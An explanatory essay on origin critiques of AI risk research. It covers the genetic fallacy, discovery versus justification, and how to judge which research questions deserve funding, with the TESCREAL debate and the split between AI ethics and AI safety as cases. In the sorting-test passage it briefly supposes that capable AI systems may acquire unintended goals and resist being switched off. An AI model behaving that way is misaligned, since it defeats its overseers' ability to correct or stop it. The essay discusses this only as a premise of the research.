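# What the origins of AI risk research can show about its priorities, even where its claims are true

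## Why the origin of an idea might matter even if the idea is true

An origin critique is an argument about an idea or a field of research based on how it came about. Philosophers also call it a genealogical critique. Critics have made such arguments about religions, moral codes and sciences, and more recently about research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these critics want to show that a belief is false. Others accept the belief, at least for the sake of argument, but object to which questions people go on to study and which they leave alone.

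### The genetic fallacy

The usual reply to an origin critique is that it commits the genetic fallacy, which means treating a claim's origin as if it settled whether the claim is true. Suppose a heating salesman tells a homeowner that her boiler leaks carbon monoxide. She learns that he earns a commission on every new boiler, and concludes that hers is fine. Her reasoning is bad, and dangerous. The commission gives her a reason to doubt his word and get another opinion, but it doesn't affect whether the boiler leaks. A gas engineer can test that with a meter, without knowing anything about the salesman.

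Now suppose the engineer does find a leak. The salesman was right, but his commission still explains why the homeowner has spent a month thinking about her boiler. Her roof has a hole in it. Nobody has come to her door about the hole because nobody earns a commission on the roof. If the hole is the greater danger, she has her priorities wrong, even though everything she believes about the boiler is true. Knowing about the commission doesn't show her which danger is greater, so she still has to inspect the roof.

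Researchers have priorities too. A field's research agenda is the set of questions it works on and the share of money and people each one gets. A framing is the way people pose a problem, including what they take for granted and leave out. The homeowner framed the safety of her house as a question about the boiler, and her agenda followed from that.

### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science make the point about the salesman in more technical terms. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Reichenbach separated the context of discovery, how a thinker arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, the grounds for accepting it. The distinction is older than the book, as Richardson notes in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, but the book named the two contexts and helped make the distinction standard.

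The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated how people think from how they justify their conclusions. Real thinking is vague and skips steps, he argued, so a theory of knowledge that followed it faithfully could never be logically complete. He left the study of real thinking to psychology and wanted philosophers to work on a substitute, a "rational reconstruction" that sets out the steps so that someone can check them. For example, the way a mathematician finds a theorem differs from the way he presents it to the public. Reichenbach also set social facts aside. A sociologist might report that astronomers are often musical and generally bourgeois, he wrote, but neither fact belongs to the content of astronomy. Origin critiques often rest on similar facts about who the researchers are and what circles they come from.

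The stock example is the German chemist August Kekulé. As the philosopher of science Carl Hempel tells it in *Scientific Inquiry*, Kekulé had long tried and failed to work out the structure of benzene. One evening he dozed in front of his fireplace and seemed to see atoms dancing in snakelike rows, until one snake seized its own tail. He woke with the idea of a ring. Hempel concluded that scientists may get their hypotheses from anywhere, so long as nobody accepts one until it has passed critical tests. Number mysticism partly inspired Johannes Kepler's study of the planets, and that does not count against his results.

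Chemists had good reasons to take the benzene ring seriously that did not depend on Kekulé's dream. The ring helped them see how related compounds such as toluene and phenol might form when another group of atoms replaces one hydrogen atom. According to Sutton, they soon discarded the clumsy "sausage" symbols Kekulé had used to draw the ring, but eventually accepted the cyclic formula.

Kekulé may not even have had the dream. He published his ring in 1865 and, according to Linda Hall Library's *August Kekulé*, told the story at a meeting in 1890 for the twenty-fifth anniversary of the discovery. The doubt makes no difference to the chemistry, since the benzene molecule would have the same shape if he had made the dream up. But an argument that rests on the history fails if the history is wrong.

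Philosophers have long disagreed about where Reichenbach's line between discovery and justification runs. Most take it to separate conceiving a theory from testing it. Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, argues for a narrower reading, in which both contexts describe a scientist's thinking, one as it happened and the other cleaned up, and judging the result is a separate task. The most useful version for origin critiques is a pair of questions from Thomas Sturm and Gerd Gigerenzer, which Aufrecht quotes: "How did someone come to accept that p?" and "Is p justified?" An origin story answers the first question, and people commit the genetic fallacy when they treat it as an answer to the second.

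### What justification leaves open

By his own account, Kekulé woke up and spent the rest of the night working out the consequences of his hypothesis. He had not yet tested the idea, but he judged it worth a night's work. That judgment falls between the context of discovery and the context of justification, because it concerns neither how the idea came to him nor whether it was correct.

Knowing that a claim is justified does not tell anyone whether to spend ten years on it. Hempel pointed out that a person trying to collect all the facts would have to record the shape and weight of every grain of sand on every beach. Each entry could be true and well supported, but nobody would fund the project. An established theory may also have little left to offer because its promise has already been borne out, an observation that Nyrup, in a doctoral thesis on how scientists choose hypotheses, credits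 to the philosopher Ernan McMullin.

In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan added a third question, whether an idea deserves pursuit, meaning time and resources spent working on it, whether or not anyone accepts it yet. He wanted to show that scientists can rationally work on a theory with less support than its rivals, and he proposed judging theories by how fast scientists are solving new problems with them.

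The question matters because tests apply only to ideas that somebody has already put forward. Hempel's example of childbed fever illustrates this, although he uses it to explain how tests work. In 1846, the disease killed 11.4 per cent of the mothers in the First Maternity Division of the Vienna General Hospital, against 2.7 per cent in the Second Division next door. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis tested several explanations. He ruled out overcrowding, because the Second Division was more crowded. He asked the priest who visited dying patients to come quietly by another route, in case his bell was frightening the women, but the deaths continued. He changed the position in which women gave birth, which also had no effect. Then, early in 1847, a colleague cut by a scalpel during an autopsy died with the same symptoms. Semmelweis realised that doctors and students were carrying infectious matter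 on their hands from the dissecting room to the ward. He made the students wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and in 1848 the First Division's death rate was 1.27 per cent.

Each test either eliminated a wrong explanation or supported one that was nearly right. But no test of the priest's bell could have led Semmelweis to suspect the students' hands. Hempel remarks that while he was asking about the priest, data on handwashing would have been irrelevant. Semmelweis came to the right idea late and by accident, and women died in the meantime.

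Testing may also miss assumptions that all the candidate theories share. Aufrecht reports Kathleen Okruhlik's 1994 argument that testing selects the best of the available theories, so if they all contain the same bias, the winner will too. Aufrecht's example is research on why people differ in spatial ability. Scientists proposed high levels of prenatal androgen, low levels of oestrogen, a more lateralised brain and a less lateralised one. All of these proposals assumed that men have better spatial ability than women and that the cause is biological. Those assumptions could still be true, but comparing these theories could never have exposed them if they were false. The remedy is to propose a rival theory without them and test that as well, which means changing what researchers work on.

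### AI risk research

AI risk research is the study of how AI systems could cause very large-scale harm, up to human extinction, and how to prevent it. Many people in the field call it AI safety. In its best-known branch, alignment, researchers try to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Other researchers measure systems' dangerous capabilities, try to work out what goes on inside them, or write about law and policy. The companies that build the most capable systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ many of these people and pay them from the same investment and revenue that funds the systems. Others work in universities, nonprofit institutes such as METR and Redwood Research, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Outside the companies and governments, a few rich donors supply much of the money. The largest of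 these funders is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Many of the early researchers and donors came from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of giving and working that do the most good, or from online circles that had discussed superintelligent machines since around 2000. Critics who argue from the field's origins mostly have these circles in mind.

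### The thesis and how to test it

The origin of an idea may not count against its truth but may still be a reason to question the research agenda built on it. One example is the claim that a highly capable AI system with goals nobody intended could do enormous damage. A critic may show that this idea took shape among a few writers who pictured one superintelligent machine. Whether the claim is true still depends on the evidence about AI systems. But the same history might explain why many researchers study how to give one machine the right goals, while few study what happens when thousands of systems from competing firms deal with each other. If so, a defender who accuses the critic of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin, has not answered the criticism of the research agenda.

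An odd origin doesn't show that a research agenda is bad, because good agendas can have odd origins too. Kekulé's dream explains why he worked on a ring, and a ring was the right thing to work on. So the critic also has to show that the neglected questions deserve the effort, by a standard that does not depend on who thought of them. A defender can then fairly ask what the history adds, since the critic could argue for those questions directly.

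The origin of a research agenda might matter partly because agendas seldom face a test like the one that ruled out the priest's bell. A poor choice of questions can still lead to correct answers and respectable careers, and the results need not reveal that other questions would have been more worth studying. A history may show where somebody made the choice, or that nobody ever did, and so where to look for alternatives. Whether it can do more than that is disputed. Defenders of an agenda face the same limits when they appeal to its history. Founders who saw a danger early deserve credit, but their foresight does not show that the questions they left behind are the ones to fund now.

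The assessment takes these steps, in this order:

1. Find out what the criticism attacks: a claim, the people who make it, or an agenda. Much of the quarrel over TESCREAL, an acronym by which critics link AI development to a family of futurist movements, turns on this.
2. Set a standard for what deserves research, and hold critics and defenders to it alike.
3. Decide what a history can count as evidence for.
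4. Work out how people can believe only true things and still be misled about what matters.
5. Trace where the picture of a single superintelligent agent came from.
6. Check that picture against the AI systems that companies now build and sell.
7. Test whether old concepts last because they still earn their place or because people are used to them.
8. Consider the rival history, in which the field went wrong by dropping its hardest early questions.
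9. Look at how a field passes its priorities on to newcomers.
10. Find the research that nobody did, and count it.
11. Follow one charge from start to finish: that researchers reach for technical fixes before institutions.
12. Decide what, if anything, should change.

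## Deciding what a criticism attacks

A critic of AI risk research might mean that its claims are false, that its researchers study the wrong questions, that it gets too much money, or that the wrong people run it. Each charge needs a different kind of evidence. Many critics make several of these charges at once, sometimes in a single sentence, so the first step is to separate them.

### The sorting test

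To tell whether a criticism attacks the factual claims of AI risk research or its priorities, we can suppose that all the claims are true and ask whether the critic still has a complaint. We would then grant that capable AI systems can end up with goals nobody intended, that they may resist attempts to switch them off, and that catastrophe is as likely as researchers estimate. A critic who says that AI systems can't have goals would have no complaint left. That criticism disputes the field's factual claims, so it needs evidence about AI systems. A critic who says that researchers hardly ever study how systems from rival firms deal with each other could grant every claim and still object to the field's priorities.

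If the complaint still stands, the change that would satisfy the critic shows what she is attacking. If she wants researchers to work on something else, she is attacking their choice of question. If she would leave the research as it is but cut its budget, she is attacking its share of resources. If she would accept the same work at the same budget from other people, or from the same people behaving better, she is attacking the people.

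The test works only if we grant just the factual claims. "Preventing an AI catastrophe is the world's most important problem" combines an estimate of the danger with a judgement about what matters most, so granting the whole sentence would assume an answer to the question about priorities.

Some complaints about funding are really about whether a claim is true. Suppose a critic wants a foundation to move its grants from work on extinction risk to work on discrimination by hiring software. If her reason is that extinction risk is a fantasy, she would lose that reason by accepting the field's estimates of the risk. If she thinks that people whom software already treats unfairly have a stronger claim on the money even if the risk is real, she could accept the estimates and still object.

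### Gebru and Torres on the "TESCREAL bundle"

The best-known origin critique of AI risk research is "The TESCREAL Bundle", which Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist. Longtermists hold that our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Longtermism is the L in the acronym, and the other letters stand for transhumanism (using technology to enhance human beings), Extropianism and cosmism (settling space and creating new kinds of mind), singularitarianism (expecting superhuman machine intelligence fairly soon), rationalism (a community devoted to better reasoning, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky) and effective altruism.

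Gebru and Torres ask why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Their answer starts with the history of eugenics. Jaiswal (2025) summarizes their argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The first wave of eugenicists, beginning with Francis Galton, tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. A second wave emerged in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make improvement possible within one generation. Twentieth-century eugenicists had also developed transhumanism, and the other six ideologies in the TESCREAL bundle are closely connected to it. Gebru and Torres conclude that all seven "have a common genealogy going back to first-wave eugenics".

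They add that the seven communities share members, rich backers, a preoccupation with IQ and a belief that AGI will bring either paradise or doom. On DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page, they say that the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, "resulting in systems that harm marginalized groups and centralize power". They want researchers to stop trying to build a system that does everything and instead build systems with a defined purpose.

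The critics mainly target the companies building AGI. Many AI risk researchers fear those companies too, so it helps to ask whether each of the critics' statements would still hold if the risk researchers are right.

| What Gebru and Torres say | Does it survive if the risk researchers are right? | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The goal of building AGI has roots in eugenics | Yes | Nothing yet, since it is a claim about history |
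| Discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement | Yes | People |
| Companies use the language of safety to evade accountability | Yes | People, through their conduct |
| Nobody can design proper tests for a system meant to do any task | Yes, and many of them might agree | Truth: the companies' claim that they can make AGI safe |
| The race to AGI diverts money and attention from useful research | Partly, depending on which research is useful | Share of resources |
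| Researchers should build systems with a defined purpose | Yes | Choice of question |

The point about testing is probably the strongest on the list, and it does not depend on the history. An engineer who had never heard of Galton could make it. She could also dispute it by pointing out that researchers do test general-purpose systems for particular dangerous abilities, though only for those they think to look for.

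The link from eugenics to present harm is weaker. A system that learns from prejudiced text may produce prejudiced output whoever builds it, so the harm is poor evidence that the ideology caused it. Profit is another possible cause of the race. Torres accepts in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that profit drives Microsoft and Google, but calls the ideologies "no less integral". To show that, a critic would need evidence that the companies would have spent their money differently without the ideologies.

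*Whose Safety?* (2026) uses the same history to argue that the future these movements promise leaves out Black and marginalised people. Human extinction would kill them too, so preventing it would also protect them. But that doesn't answer the complaint about whose idea of a good future guides the work, which is a criticism of the questions researchers choose to ask.

### Brennan's reply

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan concedes that the acronym helps outsiders see assumptions that people in Silicon Valley have stopped noticing. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. Yet both assume that human minds aren't special, that AI is among the most important technologies and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan's concession matters a lot to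 critics of priorities, because people seldom examine the assumptions they share with their opponents. The rival theories of spatial ability, for example, all took for granted that men have more of it.

Brennan's main objection is that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs in the bundle as holding them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without being a transhumanist. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) similarly warns that sceptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk making their target look more uniform than it is. The objection defends individuals well, but it does less to protect a research agenda, because people can work on a question without sharing the beliefs of whoever first posed it. Gebru and Torres say, in Jaiswal's summary, that not everyone working towards AGI subscribes to the ideologies. They still need to explain how the ideologies shape the work of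 people who don't hold them.

Brennan also defends the movements' use of strange thought experiments. Torres criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom for arguing that a tiny reduction in extinction risk could outweigh the certain death of many living people. Brennan answers that moral philosophers discuss repugnant cases all the time, and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on these. That is a reasonable reply to the charge that the movements are dangerous, but it has no bearing on which research a foundation should fund.

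The remaining objections do concern priorities. Brennan points out that large funders such as Open Philanthropy divide their money between present and future people, and compares them to fruit pickers, who do better taking the easy apples from many trees than stripping the fullest one. This is the right kind of answer to a complaint about how money is divided, but it leaves out how large each share is and how the AI money is split between questions. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), for instance, puts Open Philanthropy's spending on alignment-focused safety research at $336 million.

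Brennan says that the "real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is about factual matters". On this view, anyone who thinks AI might drive us extinct in 30 years will worry about AI, and anyone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. Brennan adds, "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it." If so, the history of ideas can't settle the dispute over AI and climate, because the dispute is about facts.

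But Brennan's own example suggests that philosophy does matter. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand. Given that figure, Brennan writes, most people should perhaps give climate change slightly more priority, while longtermists should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. The same estimate leads to different conclusions because the two groups give different weight to people not yet born.

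### Two common errors

Critics go wrong when they establish something about priorities and conclude from it that a claim is false. Suppose a critic counts a foundation's grants and finds that nearly all of them fund work on rogue machines. She may have found a serious imbalance, but the count is not evidence that rogue machines are a myth.

Real cases are usually less blatant. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, wrote about "rogue AI". Gebru responded in a post, reproduced in People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite's AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023), that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle and was prominently citing people like Bostrom. This is a fair remark about influence, since a famous scientist's support can move money and attention. Taking it as a rebuttal would repeat the critics' error, because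 a list of the people Bengio cites can't show whether an AI system could go rogue.

Words such as "legitimacy" make the error harder to spot. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), some critics argue that the influence of these ideologies undermines the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of the alignment agenda. The agenda's moral legitimacy might well depend on who chose it and whom they consulted. But denying its intellectual legitimacy suggests that its arguments are bad, and to show that, the critics would have to answer them.

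Defenders make the opposite error when they answer a complaint about funding by accusing the critic of the genetic fallacy. Suppose the critic says that a foundation has never funded work on how several systems interact, because its advisers grew up on stories about a single machine. The defender would do better to show that the foundation did, or to argue that such work would teach us less than work on aligning one system.

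Brennan comes close to this error at the end of the essay. After listing some questions that matter, such as how likely advanced AI is in the next century and how much risk it poses, Brennan says that Torres's critiques don't help answer them. A complaint about priorities doesn't have to, because it concerns which questions belong on the list. Brennan also makes the kind of origin argument that critics make, tracing Torres's critique to "a complete rejection of technological progress". Even if the critique did come from that, its origin wouldn't change how important a neglected question is.

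### How the two camps deal with each other

Much of this quarrel is between AI safety and AI ethics, a field whose researchers mostly study harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and poor working conditions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe the split as "a competition for both material and epistemic resources", which include funding and public attention. If they are right, a good part of the dispute is about priorities, even when the two sides argue as if it were about facts. However, they did not study funding, and they call it an open question.

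They distinguish four ways in which the two camps engage with each other:

- **Radical confrontation.** Each side tries to discredit the other. At its best this exposes whose evidence counts and which problems people consider worth funding. At its worst, critics accuse the founders of AI safety of bad intentions, and safety researchers dismiss ethics work as too small or not technical enough.
- **Disengagement.** Researchers refuse to discuss the disagreement, often by saying that they would rather get on with the technical work. Stereotypes survive as a result, such as the idea that everyone in AI safety is a committed longtermist. A defender who says "genetic fallacy" and goes back to his desk belongs here.
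- **Compartmentalised coexistence.** The camps share conferences and divide the labour, with one taking fairness and the other alignment. Nobody quarrels, but nobody asks whether the division is sensible, and problems that fall between the two get lost.
- **Critical bridging.** Researchers work out exactly where they disagree and cooperate where they can, for example by designing evaluations together.

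Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend critical bridging between AI ethics and AI safety, particularly on problems both fields already study. To find these problems, they compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety, collected up to July 2025. Researchers in both fields worry about systems nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Their methods differ more. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor the reasoning that AI systems write out before they answer, a method Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not find in the ethics papers.

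The two sets of papers have also grown more alike over the years, with safety moving towards ethics, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that AI writing tools explain some of the recent convergence. Their evidence is limited because one person categorized the papers using only titles and abstracts. A shared topic also doesn't show that either field has its priorities right.

They also admit that confrontation may sometimes be better, because a compromise can let companies look responsible while changing little. They set aside cases in which the two fields' goals are incompatible. A foundation with one grant left and two good applications faces a small version of that problem and needs a standard for choosing between them.

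## Deciding whether a question deserves research

An adviser could tell that foundation to turn down one of the two applications without thinking that anything in it is false. She would be judging its pursuit-worthiness, the philosophers' term for Laudan's question of whether it deserves work now. A critic who calls the AI risk agenda misdirected makes the same kind of judgement about a whole field. Both need a standard, because calling work misdirected requires some idea of the right direction.

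*The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, by Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, offers a template for such judgements, in which it is rational for someone to pursue something if and only if doing so helps to achieve a certain set of goals. The "someone" can be a single scientist, a research centre or an entire field. The judgement has force only if we can fairly ascribe those goals to them. For example, cancer researchers can't fairly be criticised for doing little for astronomy, because advancing astronomy isn't one of their goals.

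A critic of AI risk research may accept the field's goal of preventing a catastrophe but argue that studying the questions it neglects would serve that goal better. Or she may argue that the field should also care about other things, such as people unfairly rejected by hiring software. The second argument is harder to win, because the researchers may not share her goals.

### Rival standards

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce treated the choice of hypotheses as a problem of using limited resources well, which he called the economy of research. Hypotheses come in "an overwhelming flood", he wrote in a passage quoted in *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025), while checking each one takes time, energy and money. As Nyrup reads him, a scientist should ask how likely a hypothesis is, what resources she would need to test it, how much she would learn, and what she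 would do next if it failed. Peirce compared this to twenty questions, in which the best question narrows the possibilities whether the answer is yes or no. A scientist may therefore have good reason to test a hypothesis that she expects to fail.

Lichtenstein (2021) explains in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement* that Laudan judged a theory's present adequacy by the problems scientists had already solved with it, and whether it was worth pursuing by how quickly that record was improving. On this view, a theory that lags behind its rivals can still deserve work if it is catching up quickly.

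Duerr and Fischer object that the speed of a theory's progress depends partly on how many people are working on it. Physicists worked intensively on Einstein's general theory of relativity for about a decade after 1915, but the subject then stagnated until the mid-1950s, when it revived and grew enormously. If a theory had to be making fast progress to deserve work, general relativity would not have deserved any during those thirty years. Laudan's defenders can answer that speed is only one good reason to work on a theory. Even so, his standard would work against critics of a research agenda. A question that nobody studies makes no progress, so a funder who went by speed alone would keep paying for whatever people already work on.

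In 2014, Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer proposed a standard that does not depend on a theory's record. They hold that a theory deserves work to the extent that it could become justified, and that justification depends on how well ideas fit together. Cabrera, in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*, lists what they look for: the potential to explain things, to be consistent and to have many logical connections between its parts, along with a programme that guides further research. Cabrera thinks this ties pursuing a theory too closely to believing it. Whether a theory deserves work also depends on money, ethics and feasibility, and nobody should pursue a theory whose equations would take ten million years to write down. Šešelja and Straßer recognise practical considerations but treat them separately, and Cabrera doubts that this separation is possible.

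Nyrup argues that the explanatory power of a hypothesis, meaning how good an explanation it would provide if it were true, is mainly a reason to test the hypothesis. Many philosophers instead count explanatory power as a reason to believe the hypothesis.

One of Cabrera's examples helps show why. Newton's theory of gravity covers everything that Galileo's law of falling bodies and Kepler's laws of planetary motion cover, and a great deal more. If Newton's theory entails those laws, as philosophers usually assume, then it can't be more probable than they are, because whenever it is true they are true as well. So scientists who preferred Newton's theory can't have preferred it for being more probable. The statement that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power is almost certain, but no scientist would research it.

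Duerr and Fischer's own account combines several of these ideas. They weigh the expected epistemic gain from pursuing an idea, roughly how much people can expect to learn, against the resources this takes. The gain depends on how valuable the possible results are and how likely researchers are to reach them. Duerr and Fischer estimate it by the virtues a theory seems likely to have, such as explanatory power, simplicity and fertility. Some virtues also reduce the resources needed, as when a simple theory is easier to work with.

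Duerr and Fischer count only intellectual gains and costs, and leave money and practical benefits for later work. Practical benefits matter for AI risk research because most of its supporters want it to prevent harm. The general method of weighing gains against costs still applies, but the gains must include more than the virtues of a good theory.

### A worked example

In an invented example, two hypotheses each cost 1 unit to investigate. The first has a 10 per cent chance of being true and a payoff of 50 if it is. The second has a 70 per cent chance of being true but a payoff of only 4, perhaps because scientists have already worked out most of its consequences. Multiplying the chance by the payoff gives the expected payoff, and dividing that by the cost gives the expected payoff per unit spent.

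| | Chance of being true | Payoff if true | Cost | Expected payoff per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 10% | 50 | 1 | 5 |
| Safe bet | 70% | 4 | 1 | 2.8 |

The long shot deserves the work, although anyone who had to bet on one of the hypotheses being true should choose the other.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher would disagree with this conclusion. He argued that people who want true beliefs should pursue the better-supported theory, because work on a theory that is probably false will probably lead to more false beliefs. He made an exception for a scientist whose colleagues are already working on the likelier theory, since the community then doesn't depend on one theory being right. Nyrup replies that a reliable test of a false hypothesis will usually show that it is false, which is worth knowing. He also repeats McMullin's point that a well-supported theory may have little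 left to offer.

The table leaves out what researchers gain when a hypothesis fails. Suppose a clear refutation is worth 2 in either case. The long shot then rises from 5 to 6.8, because it has a 90 per cent chance of gaining the extra 2, while the safe bet rises only to 3.4. Physicists who planned collisions at the Large Hadron Collider were in an unusually good position, because they expected to learn something important whether or not they found the Higgs boson.

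Work on a hypothesis with hardly any chance of being true can also be justified if it takes few resources. In the late 1980s physicists tested whether there was a fifth force, with about 1 per cent of the strength of gravity and a range of around 100 metres. By the end of 1990 they regarded the hypothesis as refuted, but some of them went on with the experiments. According to Nyrup, who takes the case from the historian of physics Allan Franklin, they had already set up the apparatus, so carrying on took few further resources. They could improve their techniques and check for other departures from Newton's law of gravitation.

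Nyrup warns that such models can look more precise than the rough estimates that go into them, and he does not advise scientists to run their careers by formula. The arithmetic is more useful for finding which estimate matters most. If the long shot's payoff is 25 rather than 50, its value falls to 2.5 and the safe bet is worth more. The two are worth the same at a payoff of 28.

### The string theory dispute

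Physicists have had a long public quarrel in which people confused believing a theory with pursuing it. According to string theory, matter is made of tiny strings whose different vibrations give rise to different particles. The theory might unite gravity with the other three known forces, which physicists have failed to do by other means. But testing it directly would take far more energy than any existing accelerator can produce. The theory also allows an enormous number of solutions (a 1 followed by 500 zeros), and nobody knows which, if any, describes our universe. Even so, string theorists became one of the largest communities in theoretical physics.

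In 2006 the physicist Lee Smolin compared string theory to intelligent design. He blamed its popularity on groupthink and on physicists' desire for jobs and standing, which makes his argument an origin critique. Richard Dawid, a physicist turned philosopher, defended the string theorists in 2013, arguing that they had developed legitimate ways of assessing a theory without experiments, such as pointing out that nobody had a serious alternative.

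Cabrera thinks that both sides ran together two questions: whether physicists should believe string theory and whether they should work on it. He gives four differences between belief and pursuit:

- We mostly can't believe something at will, but a scientist can decide to work on almost anything.
- Nobody can rationally believe two theories that contradict each other, but it can be rational to pursue both. General relativity and quantum mechanics conflict in their present forms, and physicists work on both.
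- A scientist can pursue an idea that is still too vague to be true or false.
- Pursuit involves a commitment of its own, in which she uses the theory as a working assumption without having to believe it.

The confusion between believing a theory and pursuing it is easy to miss because people use words such as "trust" and "viable" for both. The physicist Peter Woit, another critic, complained that when string theory made no predictions, leading theorists chose to believe it instead of giving it up. Yet a theory without predictions may still deserve work. Dawid's argument that there is no alternative is a weak reason to believe string theory, since the true theory may not have occurred to anyone. It is a better reason to keep working on string theory, but if few physicists have had the money to look for alternatives, the lack of them is also a reason to fund a search.

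Smolin agreed that string theory was worth studying. His main complaint was that it got too much attention and other approaches too little. Neither the theory's elegance nor its lack of experimental evidence settles how resources should be divided among them.

Confusion probably doesn't explain the whole quarrel. Cabrera acknowledges that Dawid called his arguments reasons to believe string theory at a workshop in Munich in 2015, so Dawid and his critics did disagree on that point. The string theorist Joseph Polchinski calculated that the theory was 98.5 per cent likely to be true, although he also said that such calculations were beside the point. Cabrera also doesn't test his explanation against Smolin's, and he allows that groupthink may have contributed.

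### Applying the distinction to AI risk

Research on AI risk can be worth funding even if nobody has shown that an AI system could wipe out humanity, and it can be poorly chosen even if the danger is real. Critics of the research sometimes overlook the first point, and defenders sometimes overlook the second.

The critic overlooks the possibility that the question is a long shot with a very large benefit. In *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures*, Virmajoki (2023) argues that a possible crisis in science, in which an established theory breaks down, might matter enough to justify developing alternatives now, even if scientists think it unlikely. The same reasoning seems to apply to an AI catastrophe, perhaps more strongly, because researchers may not have time to develop a safety method once they need it.

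Defenders are wrong to assume that any project that mentions an important danger is itself important. Suppose two teams want to prevent the same catastrophe. One studies how to give a single system the right goals, and the other studies what happens when thousands of systems from competing firms deal with each other. The size of the catastrophe is the same for both teams, so a funder choosing between them has to compare how much each project would reduce the danger and what it would cost. Defenders often put great effort into showing how bad the outcome could be, but this can't show that they have chosen the right way to prevent it.

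Virmajoki notes the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's argument that discoveries may cost more as a research programme develops. If so, the first few people to study a neglected question may learn more than the next few hundred to join a popular field. Effective altruists, who include many of the early donors to AI risk research, already accept something like this, since they usually rank problems by size, by how neglected they are and by how much progress extra work would bring. So a critic who points to a neglected question can often appeal to the funders' own standard.

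Neglect alone doesn't show that a question deserves research, since people may ignore it because they can't make progress on it. Šešelja and colleagues, using the search for extraterrestrial intelligence as an example, argue that supporters of a speculative project have to show that they have a method and some chance of success, and that the benefits outweigh the dangers. Someone who wants to study how thousands of AI systems interact has to meet the same conditions. She may find part of her method in economics, which has long studied how large numbers of independent agents behave. Duerr and Fischer point out that it is easier to start on a new question if a neighbouring discipline already has the skills. The condition about dangers applies to the whole field, since some safety research also helps companies build more capable systems.

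A researcher's answers will also depend on the future she has in mind. Virmajoki argues that no programme is worth pursuing in itself, only in relation to a goal or a possible future. Someone who expects one company to build a single dominant system will rank the two teams differently from someone who expects many rival systems, and each may think the other has misread the evidence. Similarly, Lichtenstein found that when scientists in astronomy, geology and biology seemed to disagree about which theory was more successful, they often disagreed about which questions mattered or which theory was more promising. He adds that scientists often choose between theories without making a deliberate decision, by stressing different questions, data or methods. AI risk researchers may do the same, so there may be no decision against the neglected questions for a critic to find.

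### Who estimates the payoff

The main difficulty is that the estimates usually come from the people who chose the question. They know the subject best, but they probably wouldn't have chosen it if they had thought the payoff was small, and they have built careers on it. Their estimates can therefore be too high even if they are honest. In the worked example, an estimate twice the true figure is enough for the money to go to the wrong hypothesis.

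The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought that the first supporters of a new framework act on faith in its promise, and that scientists who share values such as simplicity and accuracy can still apply them differently. In *Kuhn and the Question of Pursuit Worthiness*, Šešelja and Straßer ask how a scientist working in one framework can then judge the promise of another without bias.

One reply is to find a different judge. Duerr and Fischer say the evaluator needn't be the person who does the work, but must know the science and be impartial. They think funding agencies and hiring committees already find such referees. That is plausible in a large, old discipline. In a small field with a few dominant donors, anyone who knows enough to judge has probably worked on the favoured questions or taken money from the same donors. An outsider may have no stake in the result but know too little to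 estimate it. A panel of insiders and outsiders would probably do better than either group alone.

Duerr and Fischer also require a judge to be consistent, so the way she weighs one idea has to fit her verdicts on others, including the past achievements she admires. A critic can use this test without estimating any payoff. If a funder accepts a 1 per cent chance of success from one project because the stakes are so high, she can't reject another project with the same stakes and costs because its chance is only 1 per cent. Duerr and Fischer expect most judges to agree eventually, because they admire similar achievements. But in a close-knit community, people may agree for the less reassuring reason that they all learned to overlook the same things.

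Šešelja and Straßer distinguish asking "Should I pursue this theory?" from asking whether pursuing it would serve science, whoever does the work. They think Kuhn neglected the second question. A researcher who has spent ten years on aligning a single system may be a poor judge of whether she should switch. She can more easily admit that someone should study how systems interact, because she loses nothing by saying so unless the funding would come from her own grant.

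Another approach, which Nyrup's model allows, is to do the calculation twice, once with the researchers' figures and once with a sceptic's. The two sides can often reach the same decision without agreeing on the figures. If the researchers put the long shot's payoff at 50 and the sceptic puts it at 35, the long shot beats the safe bet either way, and they don't need to settle the difference. If the sceptic puts it at 20, the long shot no longer beats the safe bet on the sceptic's figures, so the payoff is the number they need to discuss.

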